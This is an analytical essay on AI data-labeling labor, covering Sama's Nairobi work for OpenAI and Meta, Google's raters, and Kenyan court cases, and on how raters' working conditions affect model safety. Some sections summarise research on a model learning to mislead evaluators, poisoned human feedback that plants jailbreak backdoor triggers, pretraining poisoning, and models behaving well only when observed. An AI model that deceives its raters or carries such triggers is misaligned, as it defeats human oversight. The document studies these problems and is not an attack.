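Some data work does require particular people. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, used only annotators who were nationals of the country whose comments they labeled. Outsiders would miss too much, and the same must be true of a safety test in Swahili slang. But the whole project needed only nine people, three from each country. It chose them by nationality, so a Kenyan living in Toronto, beyond the reach of Kenya's labor inspectors, could qualify.

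Local knowledge also gives workers bargaining power only when buyers want it. Mushro found that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America. Buyers prefer European Spanish even though Latin American Spanish has far more speakers. Pidoux and colleagues similarly complain that social media platforms spend little or nothing on moderation in many African languages, even though they have moderators in Africa. A developer that doesn't much care how its model behaves in Amharic won't accept an Ethiopian labor rule in order to test the model in that language.

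Trained teams also make work harder to move. A new team's early batches are the least usable, so a developer that moves a project loses some weeks of good data. Workers at Sama's Nairobi center stayed for an average of 25 months in 2020, according to a study by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar that Vota (2026) discusses in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. That is long enough to get good at a job, but it didn't protect the 1,108 people to whom Sama gave notice in April 2026, after Meta ended a contract.

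Government security clearance ties work to a place more firmly than any of these, but it keeps the work out of host states. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, so testing a model on classified material about weapons will stay there. This may be the most safety-relevant data work of all.

### The price of a raise and the price of an inspection

The Sama layoffs can be used to estimate the cost of a wage rule. Atkin and Schoar put pay at the Nairobi center at about $301 a month with benefits, which comes to about $4 million a year for 1,108 people. A worker laid off in 2026 told Arends that the job paid about $230 a month before tax, which would lower the total to about $3.1 million.

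Doubling everyone's pay would therefore cost at most about $4 million more. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the raise would equal about two hours of that spending. If the vendor added a margin and charged the developer three times the cost of the raise, the charge would equal about six hours.

A developer that can afford the raise might still leave, because moving is cheap too. Suppose a replacement team in another country, working at the old wage, produced nothing usable for six weeks. The developer would waste about $460,000 in wages but would recover that within another six weeks by avoiding the raise. If it cared only about its labor budget, it would move.

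The delay from moving might keep the work in Nairobi. Six weeks without good ratings could hold up a model with billions of dollars at stake, and a few million dollars is small by comparison. So a wage rule is probably safe when the work is urgent and the team is good. It is riskier for routine labeling that can wait, which is what many host states mostly have.

Suppose Kenya instead gave its inspectors the right to read raters' instructions and work records. An inspector who found that raters had 40 seconds to decide whether an answer would help someone make a nerve agent could demand that they get more time, which would give Kenya real influence over safety. Inspections would cost the developer almost nothing, but they would expose the kind of information that Google reportedly left Scale AI to protect. The instructions set out in detail how the developer wants its model to behave, and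 the answers that raters judge show what an unreleased model can do.

The developer could keep its image labeling in Nairobi and send only the nerve-agent project to a country with no such rule. The rule would appear to be a success, because Kenya would keep most of the jobs and its inspectors would have full access to the work that remained, but that work would matter least for safety.

So the rules developers would accept most readily, such as higher pay, may do little to change the model, while the rules that could change it give developers a reason to move the sensitive work elsewhere. No one has tested this directly, because no host state seems to have tried an access rule for data work. There are some reasons to think the dilemma is less severe than it looks.

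Google apparently worried that a competitor would see its data. A developer might tolerate labor inspectors, who are not competitors, if they read records on site, took no copies and faced prosecution for leaking. It would still need to trust Kenya's government to keep the data secret, and that trust would take years to build. Kenya could also limit the access rule to local-language testing, where developers have fewer alternatives, though the rule would then cover few workers. Developers' threat to leave would also be weaker if neighboring countries adopted the same rule.

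A slower strategy would start with pay and job security. Better jobs should keep people longer, and an experienced team is harder to replace, so a government could ask for the records later, when the work would be harder to move. Sama's history is not encouraging. It paid roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage at the time of the study, and the worker who spoke to Arends had been there for more than ten years when the contract ended.

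## How working conditions affect model safety

A labor rule can make models safer only if it changes a working condition, that change affects the data, the data changes how the model behaves, and the new behavior reduces a real risk. Researchers have tested several of these links separately, but no published study has followed a labor standard through to a safety outcome. Each channel below therefore relies on inference for at least one link.

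The table grades six channels by how well evidence supports the two middle links.

| Channel | Do conditions change the data? | Does the data change the model? | Grade | Risks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, pay and the right to refuse | Yes for practice, probably for deadlines, barely for bonuses | Yes | Moderate | False or misleading answers, flattery |
| Passing tasks to chatbots | Plausible, untested | Probably | Weak | Errors that raters copy from a chatbot |
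| Careless or malicious labels | Unknown | Yes, sometimes dramatically | Weak | Weakened refusals, hidden triggers |
| Who the raters are | Yes, through hiring | Yes | Moderate | Toxic or biased answers |
| Red-teamers' coverage and stamina | Plausible, untested | Yes, if the developer acts on the findings | Weak | Misuse, unnoticed ways past safeguards |
| Workers as witnesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | A few cases | Illegal or reckless instructions |

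### Time, pay and the right to refuse

The best experiment on pay comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited through the website Prolific to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, raters working alone were right 67.3 percent of the time. Another group, which could double its hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent right, scored 68.9 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The bonus seemed to help on sentences the AI had got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, but that result is barely statistically significant and is one of many comparisons in the paper.

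Practice may have made more difference. When the researchers later repeated the test with the same pool of raters, accuracy was 74.1 percent on the hard sentences and 82.7 percent on the full set of 1,918, up from 75.1 percent on the full set. By then, some raters had already done this task, or similar ones for other teams, though the weaker raters may also have dropped out. If practice explains the improvement, job security could do more for accuracy than bonuses. A bonus is also a poor stand-in for a higher wage, which might keep good raters in the job longer.

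The effect of deadlines is harder to assess. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small language model with human feedback and paid 35 people to judge its answers to questions about long passages. The evaluators had three minutes per question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. They approved 41.0 percent of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent afterwards, although the model had barely become more accurate. It had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. In a similar test with computer programs and a ten-minute limit, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

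The experiment never varied the three-minute limit, so it doesn't show that the limit caused the problem. The reward model behind the 65.1 percent figure was trained on data from people who had no time limit, and the language model still learned to mislead. This suggests that longer deadlines for raters wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem, though those people also differed from the later evaluators in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

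Studies that only observe how fast people work find little connection between speed and label quality. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They took 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on the rest, but right and wrong answers both took 55 seconds on average. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between them fell by more than 32 points over eight batches, but it had no clear connection with their speed.

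This doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because people naturally spend longer on harder items. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that strict, imposed viewing limits reduce performance and that long sessions without breaks make answers more erratic. It recommends hourly pay based on how long tasks really take, with more for complicated items. A legal minimum of, say, 60 seconds per item would have little evidence behind it, but a requirement to pay workers for time beyond the estimate would be easier to defend.

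### What Google's raters described

Raters who work on Google's models have described many of these pressures. Most of the public accounts come from raters at GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi that employed about 1,400 raters in the United States under a Google contract in 2025 (Fraizer 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*).

Google contractors' complaints go back to Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes instructions telling contractors they did not need to perform a "rigorous fact check". In one training example, they had to judge Bard's advice on the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

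Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialist material they lacked the expertise to judge. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, recounts that Google then told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training might therefore score an answer about chemotherapy on its clarity. Google told TechCrunch at the time that raters' scores do not directly change its algorithms, but that in aggregate they help it measure how well its systems work. Google's description is probably accurate for some ratings, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

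In 2025, raters told The Guardian that their deadlines had shrunk. Rachael Sawyer, who works for GlobalLogic, said the time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, during which a rater had to read, check and score answers of around 500 words each. Sawyer also said the safety guidelines had changed early that year. The model had previously been barred from using racial slurs, but under the new guidelines it could repeat a slur that the user had typed, but not introduce one. Google said its policy on hate speech had not changed.

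Meanwhile, raters were losing ways to check their judgments with one another. In January 2025 Ricardo Levario, a GlobalLogic team lead, used the company's chat channels to help circulate a union survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned use of those channels during working hours. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi and lost his job the next working morning. By May, Fraizer reports, content moderators were not allowed to ask each other too many questions, though GlobalLogic still expected 97 percent accuracy. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* cites a Wired report that GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters that year.

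Most of this testimony comes from people in a dispute with their employer, and it doesn't show that Gemini became less accurate. It does match what other raters report. In the AWU-CWA survey, 69 percent of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said that time was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater at Telus, another vendor, had five paid minutes to decide whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. The union recruited survey respondents through social media and worker networks, so they may be unhappier than raters in general.

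A right to skip a task without losing pay would address the expertise problem directly, and it seems to be the most promising labor rule in this channel. The developer would get fewer labels from people guessing and would have to find qualified raters for the skipped tasks. The rule would do nothing about the slurs. If Google decided that its model may repeat them, better-paid, better-rested raters would apply that decision more consistently, because good working conditions help a developer get the behavior it asks for.

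### Tasks passed to chatbots

Workers who are paid by the item or racing a timer have a good reason to let a chatbot do the job. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and estimated, from their keystrokes and a program that detects synthetic text, that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. A larger follow-up published in 2025 estimated the share at about 30 percent. Asking workers not to use chatbots and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half, but their summaries then left out more of the essential information.

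Both estimates are old for this field, and chatbots are now much better. Both also concern writing tasks, and a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better leaves no text for a detector to examine.

Workers who secretly use a chatbot might produce more accurate labels, but they would probably be a weaker check on the developer's model, because a chatbot probably shares many of the model's mistakes. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time on the full set, compared with 75.1 percent for the human raters. Jain and colleagues tested a similar situation. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, much as a worker who pastes the question into a chatbot would, did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences where the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotations did better overall than unaided raters,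 at 73.3 percent against 67.3 percent.

It is unknown whether better conditions would reduce chatbot use. Hourly pay removes some of the temptation because finishing early earns nothing extra, but a bored worker would still be tempted.

### Careless and malicious labels

Raters' carelessness does less damage when it is random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who carefully judges a share c of the items and flips a coin for the rest. If careful raters prefer answer A with probability p, the developer sees A chosen with probability cp + (1 − c)/2. The coin flips move this probability toward 50 percent but never past it. If careful raters usually prefer A, then with enough ratings the reward model still learns that A is better.

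Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that strain could push many raters in the same direction rather than make them guess at random. Suppose rested raters choose an accurate but unwelcome answer over a reassuring false one 60 percent of the time, and exhausted raters do so only 20 percent of the time. If exhausted raters supply 40 percent of the labels, the accurate answer wins 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 percent of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the false one higher. If the exhausted raters had chosen at random, the accurate answer would have won 56 percent.

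Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help, because each new batch would contain the same mixture. Checking how often raters agree might not help either, since exhausted raters could agree with one another. But this is a hypothesis about the effects of strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labeling, with less from rating ordinary answers. Preference datasets rarely record a rater's workload or breaks, so even the developers may be unable to test the hypothesis on their existing data.

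The effect of bad labels on the model is much better established. *How Humans Help LLMs* reproduces results from a 2024 experiment in which Gao and colleagues deliberately corrupted preference data. Raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points could lower the trained model's win rate (how often a judge preferred its answers) by 30 points. Win rate measures general quality, though, and a model could lose many such comparisons without becoming dangerous.

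Deliberate sabotage is a more serious risk. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr found that a malicious rater who corrupted about 5 percent of the preference data could plant a hidden trigger phrase that made the finished model comply with harmful requests. On a project with 40 equally busy raters, each supplies 2.5 percent of the data, so two would have to work together. Other stages of training may be more exposed. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents in the pre-training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion.

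Data workers have little to do with pre-training data, and the 2025 attack only made models produce gibberish. Still, the two experiments show that a few people with access can do lasting harm, and that a larger model or dataset doesn't always protect against this.

It is unclear whether a labor standard would stop raters who deliberately sabotage training data. No study has tested whether badly treated raters do this more often, and a better wage won't deter someone who is being paid to plant a trigger. Developers already check raters' work by hiding questions with known answers among the real ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) found that raters who passed such checks were also more accurate on the rest of a set of safety comparisons. The checks would miss a saboteur who answers correctly on everything except the items they want to corrupt.

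### Whose judgments the model learns

Raters differ in what they consider offensive or kind. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models that the researchers trained on different groups' preferences also behaved differently.

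This is the most complete evidence for any of the six channels, because the same study traces differences among raters to differences in the models. But hiring mostly determines who the raters are. When OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, it used about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, around 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. A host state's labor law could have raised the Filipino contractors' pay without changing how many of them OpenAI hired.

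Labor rules can indirectly affect who does data work, and not always for the better. In the AWU-CWA survey, 34 percent of respondents reported a disability, and many valued being able to work from home. A state that required data work to be done in offices, where inspectors could see it, would probably exclude some of these workers.

How developers process the ratings may matter as much as who gives them. Ali and colleagues found that training on the raters' disagreements reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on their majority vote. A rule on data quality could address that choice, but a rule on wages or hours would not.

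### Red-teamers' coverage and stamina

Red-teaming depends heavily on a few persistent people. In Anthropic's 2022 study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on its models, and about 50 of them wrote roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Early in 2025 the company invited the public to attack a version of a filter it had trained on synthetic examples. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four passed every level. Only one of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on all the questions.

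Paid red-teamers may get far less time than it takes to find a universal jailbreak. AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed a former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, whose project gave workers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing to those who failed. At the rate in Anthropic's public test, finding one universal jailbreak would take 1,850 such slots. This comparison overstates the problem because most red-teaming looks for easier failures, but the hardest failures to find often matter most.

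Paying testers only for successful attacks also distorts the results. A tester who needs the money will try attacks that usually work, and has little reason to spend two hours on an odd idea or an unfamiliar language. The developer also needs to know about failed attempts to estimate how often the model resists attacks. Anthropic's public test also offered cash prizes for success, but its participants were volunteers who could treat it as a puzzle.

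Paying red-teamers by the hour would be cheap and would address the incentive against thoroughness that success-only pay clearly creates. But no one has compared what hourly and success-only testers find, or measured how results change over a long shift. The grade in the table is weak for that reason, and it could rise quickly if a developer ran such an experiment.

### Labeling abuse for OpenAI's filter

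OpenAI's contracts with Sama are the clearest case of safety work harming the workers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, *Time*, 2023) gives the full account.

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 and began sending it tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide. About three dozen workers labeled them in three teams, for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. OpenAI trained a filter on the labels and also used the work to help remove toxic text from its training data.

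Three employees reported a pace of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama said the quota was 70. The employees' figures would allow two to four minutes per passage, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read. The amount OpenAI paid slightly supports Sama's figure. OpenAI said it ended up paying for about $150,000 of work, which buys 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 shifts. That comes to about 93,000 labels at 70 passages a shift and about 200,000 at 150. "Tens of thousands" of passages fits the lower total, but the higher total would also fit if several people labeled each passage, which would be ordinary practice.

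All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of abuse. They were entitled to counseling, but said sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive, and unhelpful when they happened. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Poor communication also affected the labels. One worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which a rape victim begins to reciprocate, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

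Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early. The employees no longer had to read such passages, but most moved to lower-paid work without their bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. "For us, it was a way to provide for our families," one recalled telling managers. A year later Sama gave up all its work with sensitive content and cut about 200 jobs.

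The filter made ChatGPT safer for the public, but the labeling work behind it harmed the health of people in Nairobi. Ending the work protected them but also took away their income and OpenAI's supply of labels. OpenAI still launched ChatGPT nine months later, so the loss of labels didn't prevent a working filter, though nobody outside the company knows whether more labels would have improved it.

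To protect workers, a state could limit their daily exposure to disturbing material instead of ending the work. If Kenya had capped exposure at two hours a day, the labeling that three dozen people did for OpenAI in nine-hour shifts would have been spread across about 160 people, who would have spent the rest of the day on other work. OpenAI would have received the same number of labels at nearly the same cost. Whether this would have reduced the total harm depends on how harm grows with exposure. The cap would help if the seventh hour hurts much more than the first, but it would hurt more people if even a little exposure can traumatize someone. In the AWU-CWA survey, only 1 percent of respondents had a timed cap on sensitive work, and 62 percent had no mental health support from their employer.

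Some workers want a limit on how long people stay in the job instead of a daily cap. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, suggested to AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people should do sensitive work for six months to a year at most, then move to a different role at the same pay. That may be better for their health, but it moves people off the task just as they have become good at it. If practice helps moderators as much as it seems to have helped DeepMind's fact-checkers, a daily cap would reduce model safety less than a limit on tenure.

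Developers can also reduce exposure by training filters on synthetic examples, as Anthropic has done. People still have to read some of the output, and data work other than building chatbot filters also causes harm. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes an interview with Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day in Kenya and then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

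### Workers as witnesses

Workers with access to instructions and unreleased models may notice wrongdoing that no regulator could see. For example, in February 2022, near the end of its contracts with OpenAI, Sama began a pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for the company and delivered 1,400. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse.

Sama says that OpenAI sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the pilot had begun, and that its East Africa team raised concerns with executives right away. Sama then ended the pilot and gave notice on all its OpenAI work. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, and that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

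Here an objection from staff stopped an illegal project within weeks, though it may not have been the only cause. Four employees said managers blamed the cancellation on a *Time* article, published that same month, about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. The cancellation also cost the objectors' colleagues income, which is a reason workers might keep quiet.

The Google raters' experience is more discouraging. Levario complained about restrictions on discussing pay and conditions, not about Gemini's safety, but a rater who had found a safety problem would have seen how quickly Levario lost his job. GIZ reports that confidentiality agreements routinely keep data workers from reporting harm. Protection against dismissal would help, and it can be justified without evidence about label accuracy.

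Workers can see only what their tasks involve. A rater might notice that new guidelines let a model repeat slurs, but would not know whether the developer had ignored an internal finding that the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Capability, deception and the decision to release

Better labels could make a model more capable without making it much safer. Most of the best-paid data work already goes into making models more useful, and more accurate chemistry advice is also available to people who would misuse it. Raters who check facts improve both safety and usefulness. Raters who decide whether the model should refuse a request affect safety more specifically, but their work has been the easiest to replace with AI feedback.

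Even where accuracy matters for safety, the gains from better-trained raters may be small. DeepMind's researchers got better results by letting the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and giving people only the other 280, or 15 percent of the total. Practice raised the raters' accuracy on those sentences by about seven points, which would have raised accuracy on the whole set by only about one point. That point may matter more than its size suggests, because the AI most needed help on those sentences. Still, a government that promised safer models through better-trained fact-checkers would be promising only a very small improvement.

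Better working conditions for data workers can do little about some dangers. A model learns much of what it knows about pathogens or hacking in pre-training, from text and code that no rater has judged, and further training in programming relies heavily on automatic checks. Careful raters and red-teamers can help the developer teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who gets past the refusals or steals the model can still use the underlying ability.

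Deception by the model is even harder to address, because raters judge only what they can see. A model that behaved well only when observed would earn high scores from even the most conscientious raters. The model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues misled people without anyone intending it, because persuasive wrong answers earned approval. A technique that detected deliberately planted deception almost perfectly did no better than chance on that model. Breaks and better pay might make raters a little harder to fool, but detecting this kind of deception takes research on the models themselves.

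Labor rules do not govern decisions to train a larger model or release one. Red-teamers with fair contracts and plenty of time might find and report a serious flaw, and the company could still launch the product on schedule.

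## Whether workers' own courts can reach the developer

A labor rule that binds only the vendor gives a developer little reason to change, because the developer can hire another vendor. The fourth premise therefore requires a host state to hold the developer responsible. Kenya has come closest. Since 2022, former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have been suing Sama, the vendor that hired them, and Meta, which runs Facebook and also trains large AI models. Kenyan judges have agreed to hear the claims against Meta, but no ruling that still stands makes Meta liable, and almost four years after the first suit the cases had not gone to trial.

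### Two lawsuits and 183 moderators

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moved to Nairobi to moderate Facebook for Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting, as Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Sama replied that it had dismissed Motaung lawfully and that a foreigner living outside Kenya had no right to bring the case. Meta asked Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court to drop it from the suit, arguing that its companies are American and Irish, do no business in Kenya and are not subject to the Kenyan constitution.

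In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to throw out Motaung's claim against Meta in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Ruling Petition No. E071 of 2022* (2023). He was not yet satisfied that the court had jurisdiction over Meta, because Motaung had not obtained the permission he needed to serve legal papers on a company abroad. Gakeri let him correct the mistake and gave permission in January 2024. The 2023 ruling was therefore narrower than a decision that Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over Meta, which is how Nothias and others treat it.

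Meanwhile, Sama was leaving the moderation business. At a staff meeting on January 10, 2023, it announced that it would make 260 moderators redundant. In March, 43 of them sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the vendor taking over the work. They alleged that the redundancies were a sham to punish moderators for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Majorel was recruiting moderators while Sama was laying off its own, according to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*.

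More moderators joined the suit in April. News reports count 184, 185 or 186 claimants, and the judgments also disagree. In *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), the court says that 183 people joined the original 43, which would make 226, but its list names 183 petitioners in total. One name appears twice, so the true number is probably 183 or 182. The figure of 186 seems to come from the title of Meta's later appeal, "Motaung & 186 others", which counts Sama among the others.

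In the same April ruling, Justice Nduma Nderi held that the court could hear these moderators' claims against Meta. The alleged violations happened in Kenya, and it made no difference whether they happened in an office or inside Meta's software. The moderators did not need a contract with Meta either, because a company can violate the rights of people under its control without one.

### Why one judge treated Meta as the employer

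On June 2, 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya went much further in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, finding that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and Sama merely its agent, although the moderators' contracts were with Sama.

Ongaya relied on a 2006 English appeal decision, which held that the essentials of employment are a duty to provide paid work, a duty to do it, and control. The money can pass through someone else. Meta supplied the work through SRT, its own moderation software. SRT gave each moderator one post after another to judge under Facebook's rules, and it recorded their speed, accuracy and time spent on bathroom breaks. Part of the moderators' pay depended on these results, which Sama's managers transferred to payslips. Sama recruited and trained the moderators and provided their office, a role the judge compared to that of a human resources manager.

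Mahlet Yilma, one of the moderators, said in a sworn statement that they had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video, spend no more than 60 seconds on an average item, and get through 500 to 1,000 items a day. A moderator who reviewed 1,000 items in eight hours without a break would have about 29 seconds for each, less than the 30 seconds of viewing each video required. Not every item was a video, but on those numbers Meta's software had more influence over a moderator's decisions than anyone at Sama.

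The finding rested on limited evidence. Ongaya had excluded Meta's affidavit because of doubts about whether the witness had ever appeared before the notary, and Majorel's affidavits because the lawyer who certified them had no current license. Nobody had produced the contract between Meta and its vendors. Ongaya accepted that Meta may outsource moderation, but reasoned that it must then show how the contract divides an employer's duties, and that because it had not, it carried all of them.

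Under that reasoning, a developer could avoid being found an employer by producing a carefully written outsourcing contract. Ongaya contrasted the case with one from 2022 in which the logistics company Bolloré had produced its outsourcing agreement, and the court found that the contractor was the only employer. Kenya would still learn what the developer's contract says, which host states usually cannot find out.

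The reasoning also fits some kinds of data work better than others. Facebook's moderators spent all day in Meta's software. A rater on a platform such as Scale AI's uses the vendor's software, and the vendor delivers finished batches to the developer. The developer still writes the instructions, but it does not measure each person's work minute by minute. A developer that feared liability could leave all the measuring to the vendor, though it would then know less about how carefully the raters were working.

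### Orders on jobs, pay and care

Ongaya also issued orders to protect the moderators until trial. Meta and Sama could not carry out the redundancies or worsen anyone's terms, and they had to extend contracts that were about to expire. Meta could not give the region's moderation to Majorel or another agent unless the existing moderators kept their jobs. The companies had to provide proper medical and psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling" and resolve the immigration status of moderators from abroad. The judge also told the government to report on how well Kenyan law protects digital workers.

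In August 2023 the two sides entered mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya. The talks collapsed in October, as Obulutsa, Ross and Potter (2023) reported for Reuters. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. Sama said that it was disappointed, that it was complying with all court orders and that it had reached separate agreements with about 60 moderators. Meta declined to comment.

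The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, saying they had not received the pay the court had ordered. The court refused in December 2023. The German broadcaster DW reported that Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the claimants, had told Reuters that the June ruling was still their most important win.

### What survived the appeal

The Court of Appeal issued two judgments on September 20, 2024. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), it dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction, which news coverage mostly reported as a defeat for Meta. But the judges left open whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether the violations took place there and whether Meta employed the moderators. They wrote that these were questions of fact that only a full hearing could settle.

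The moderators lost in the other judgment, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), which dealt with appeals against Ongaya's ruling. The judges set aside Ongaya's orders because he "was actually writing a final judgment" at a preliminary stage, as quoted in The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. Muthoni's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (2024) reports that they also thought it unfair to order psychiatric care before hearing the companies' side.

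| Date | What the labor court decided | Question | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta stays in Motaung's case, but Motaung needs permission to serve it abroad | Jurisdiction | Court of Appeal upheld it |
| April 2023 | The court can hear the 183 moderators' claims against Meta | Jurisdiction | Court of Appeal upheld it |
| June 2023 | Meta is the principal employer and must keep the moderators in work until trial | Provisional view of liability | Court of Appeal overturned it |
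| December 2023 | Meta is not in contempt of the June orders | Compliance | The June orders no longer exist |
| January 2024 | Motaung may serve Meta abroad | Jurisdiction | It stands |

Some accounts of the case still present the June ruling as current law. Nothias (2026), for example, describes it without mentioning that the Court of Appeal had overturned it. Foxglove (2023) noted at the time that the court would have to confirm the ruling when it heard the main case. A trial judge could still adopt Ongaya's reasoning, with better evidence from both sides, unless Kenyan lawmakers settle the question first by passing their bill on vendor liability.

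### Still no trial

Nderi was due to rule in both cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed the rulings without setting a new date. Capital News (2026) reports that the frustrated claimants were considering asking the chief justice to step in. The postponement delayed the trial, so the rulings were probably about procedure rather than fault.

It is unclear whether Nderi has ruled since. In July 2026, the timeline kept by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks such lawsuits, still ended with the postponement. *Latest Sama News & Updates*, on the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, includes an undated headline that the labor court had ruled for 187 former moderators. That could refer to a new ruling by Nderi or be an old story about June 2023. A final judgment against Meta would probably have been reported more widely.

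In 2026 another 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama over trauma and exploitation, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. They claimed 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), or 120 million shillings (roughly $930,000) each.

The best-known figure for the 2023 suit, $1.6 billion, is harder to believe. DW reports that 185 moderators are claiming that amount, which would be more than $8 million each. Nothias writes that claimants in a separate suit, over hate speech on Facebook during Ethiopia's civil war, want a fund of the same size. Reports may have attributed one suit's figure to the other.

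Kenyan courts have awarded far less in the past. Ongaya's ruling cites awards of 1.5 to 2 million shillings (up to about $15,000) to people whom the authorities had mistreated and detained for one to two weeks. Moderators who worked for years might get more, but at 2 million shillings each, 183 moderators would receive less than $3 million in total, a negligible expense for Meta.

### How Meta and Sama left

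Meta kept working with Sama after the moderators sued. Sama labeled data for Meta from 2017 to 2026 and moderated content for it from 2019 to 2023, according to Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site.

The moderation moved from Nairobi to Accra, the capital of Ghana, where The Guardian reported in April 2025 that about 150 people were moderating Meta's platforms for Majorel. Kenya's interim orders may have encouraged the move, since they stopped Meta from replacing Sama's moderators with Majorel's. The June order was meant to cover moderation for eastern and southern Africa wherever the replacements worked, but a judge in Nairobi would struggle to check who was moderating what in Accra.

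The annotation contract ended after a privacy scandal. Early in 2026, two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that Sama's annotators were labeling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Some of it showed people using the bathroom, having sex or handling bank cards. HapaKenya reports that Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on March 31 that it was investigating. The newsletter Shopifreaks reports in *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026) that Meta had paused its work with Sama that month and then ended it.

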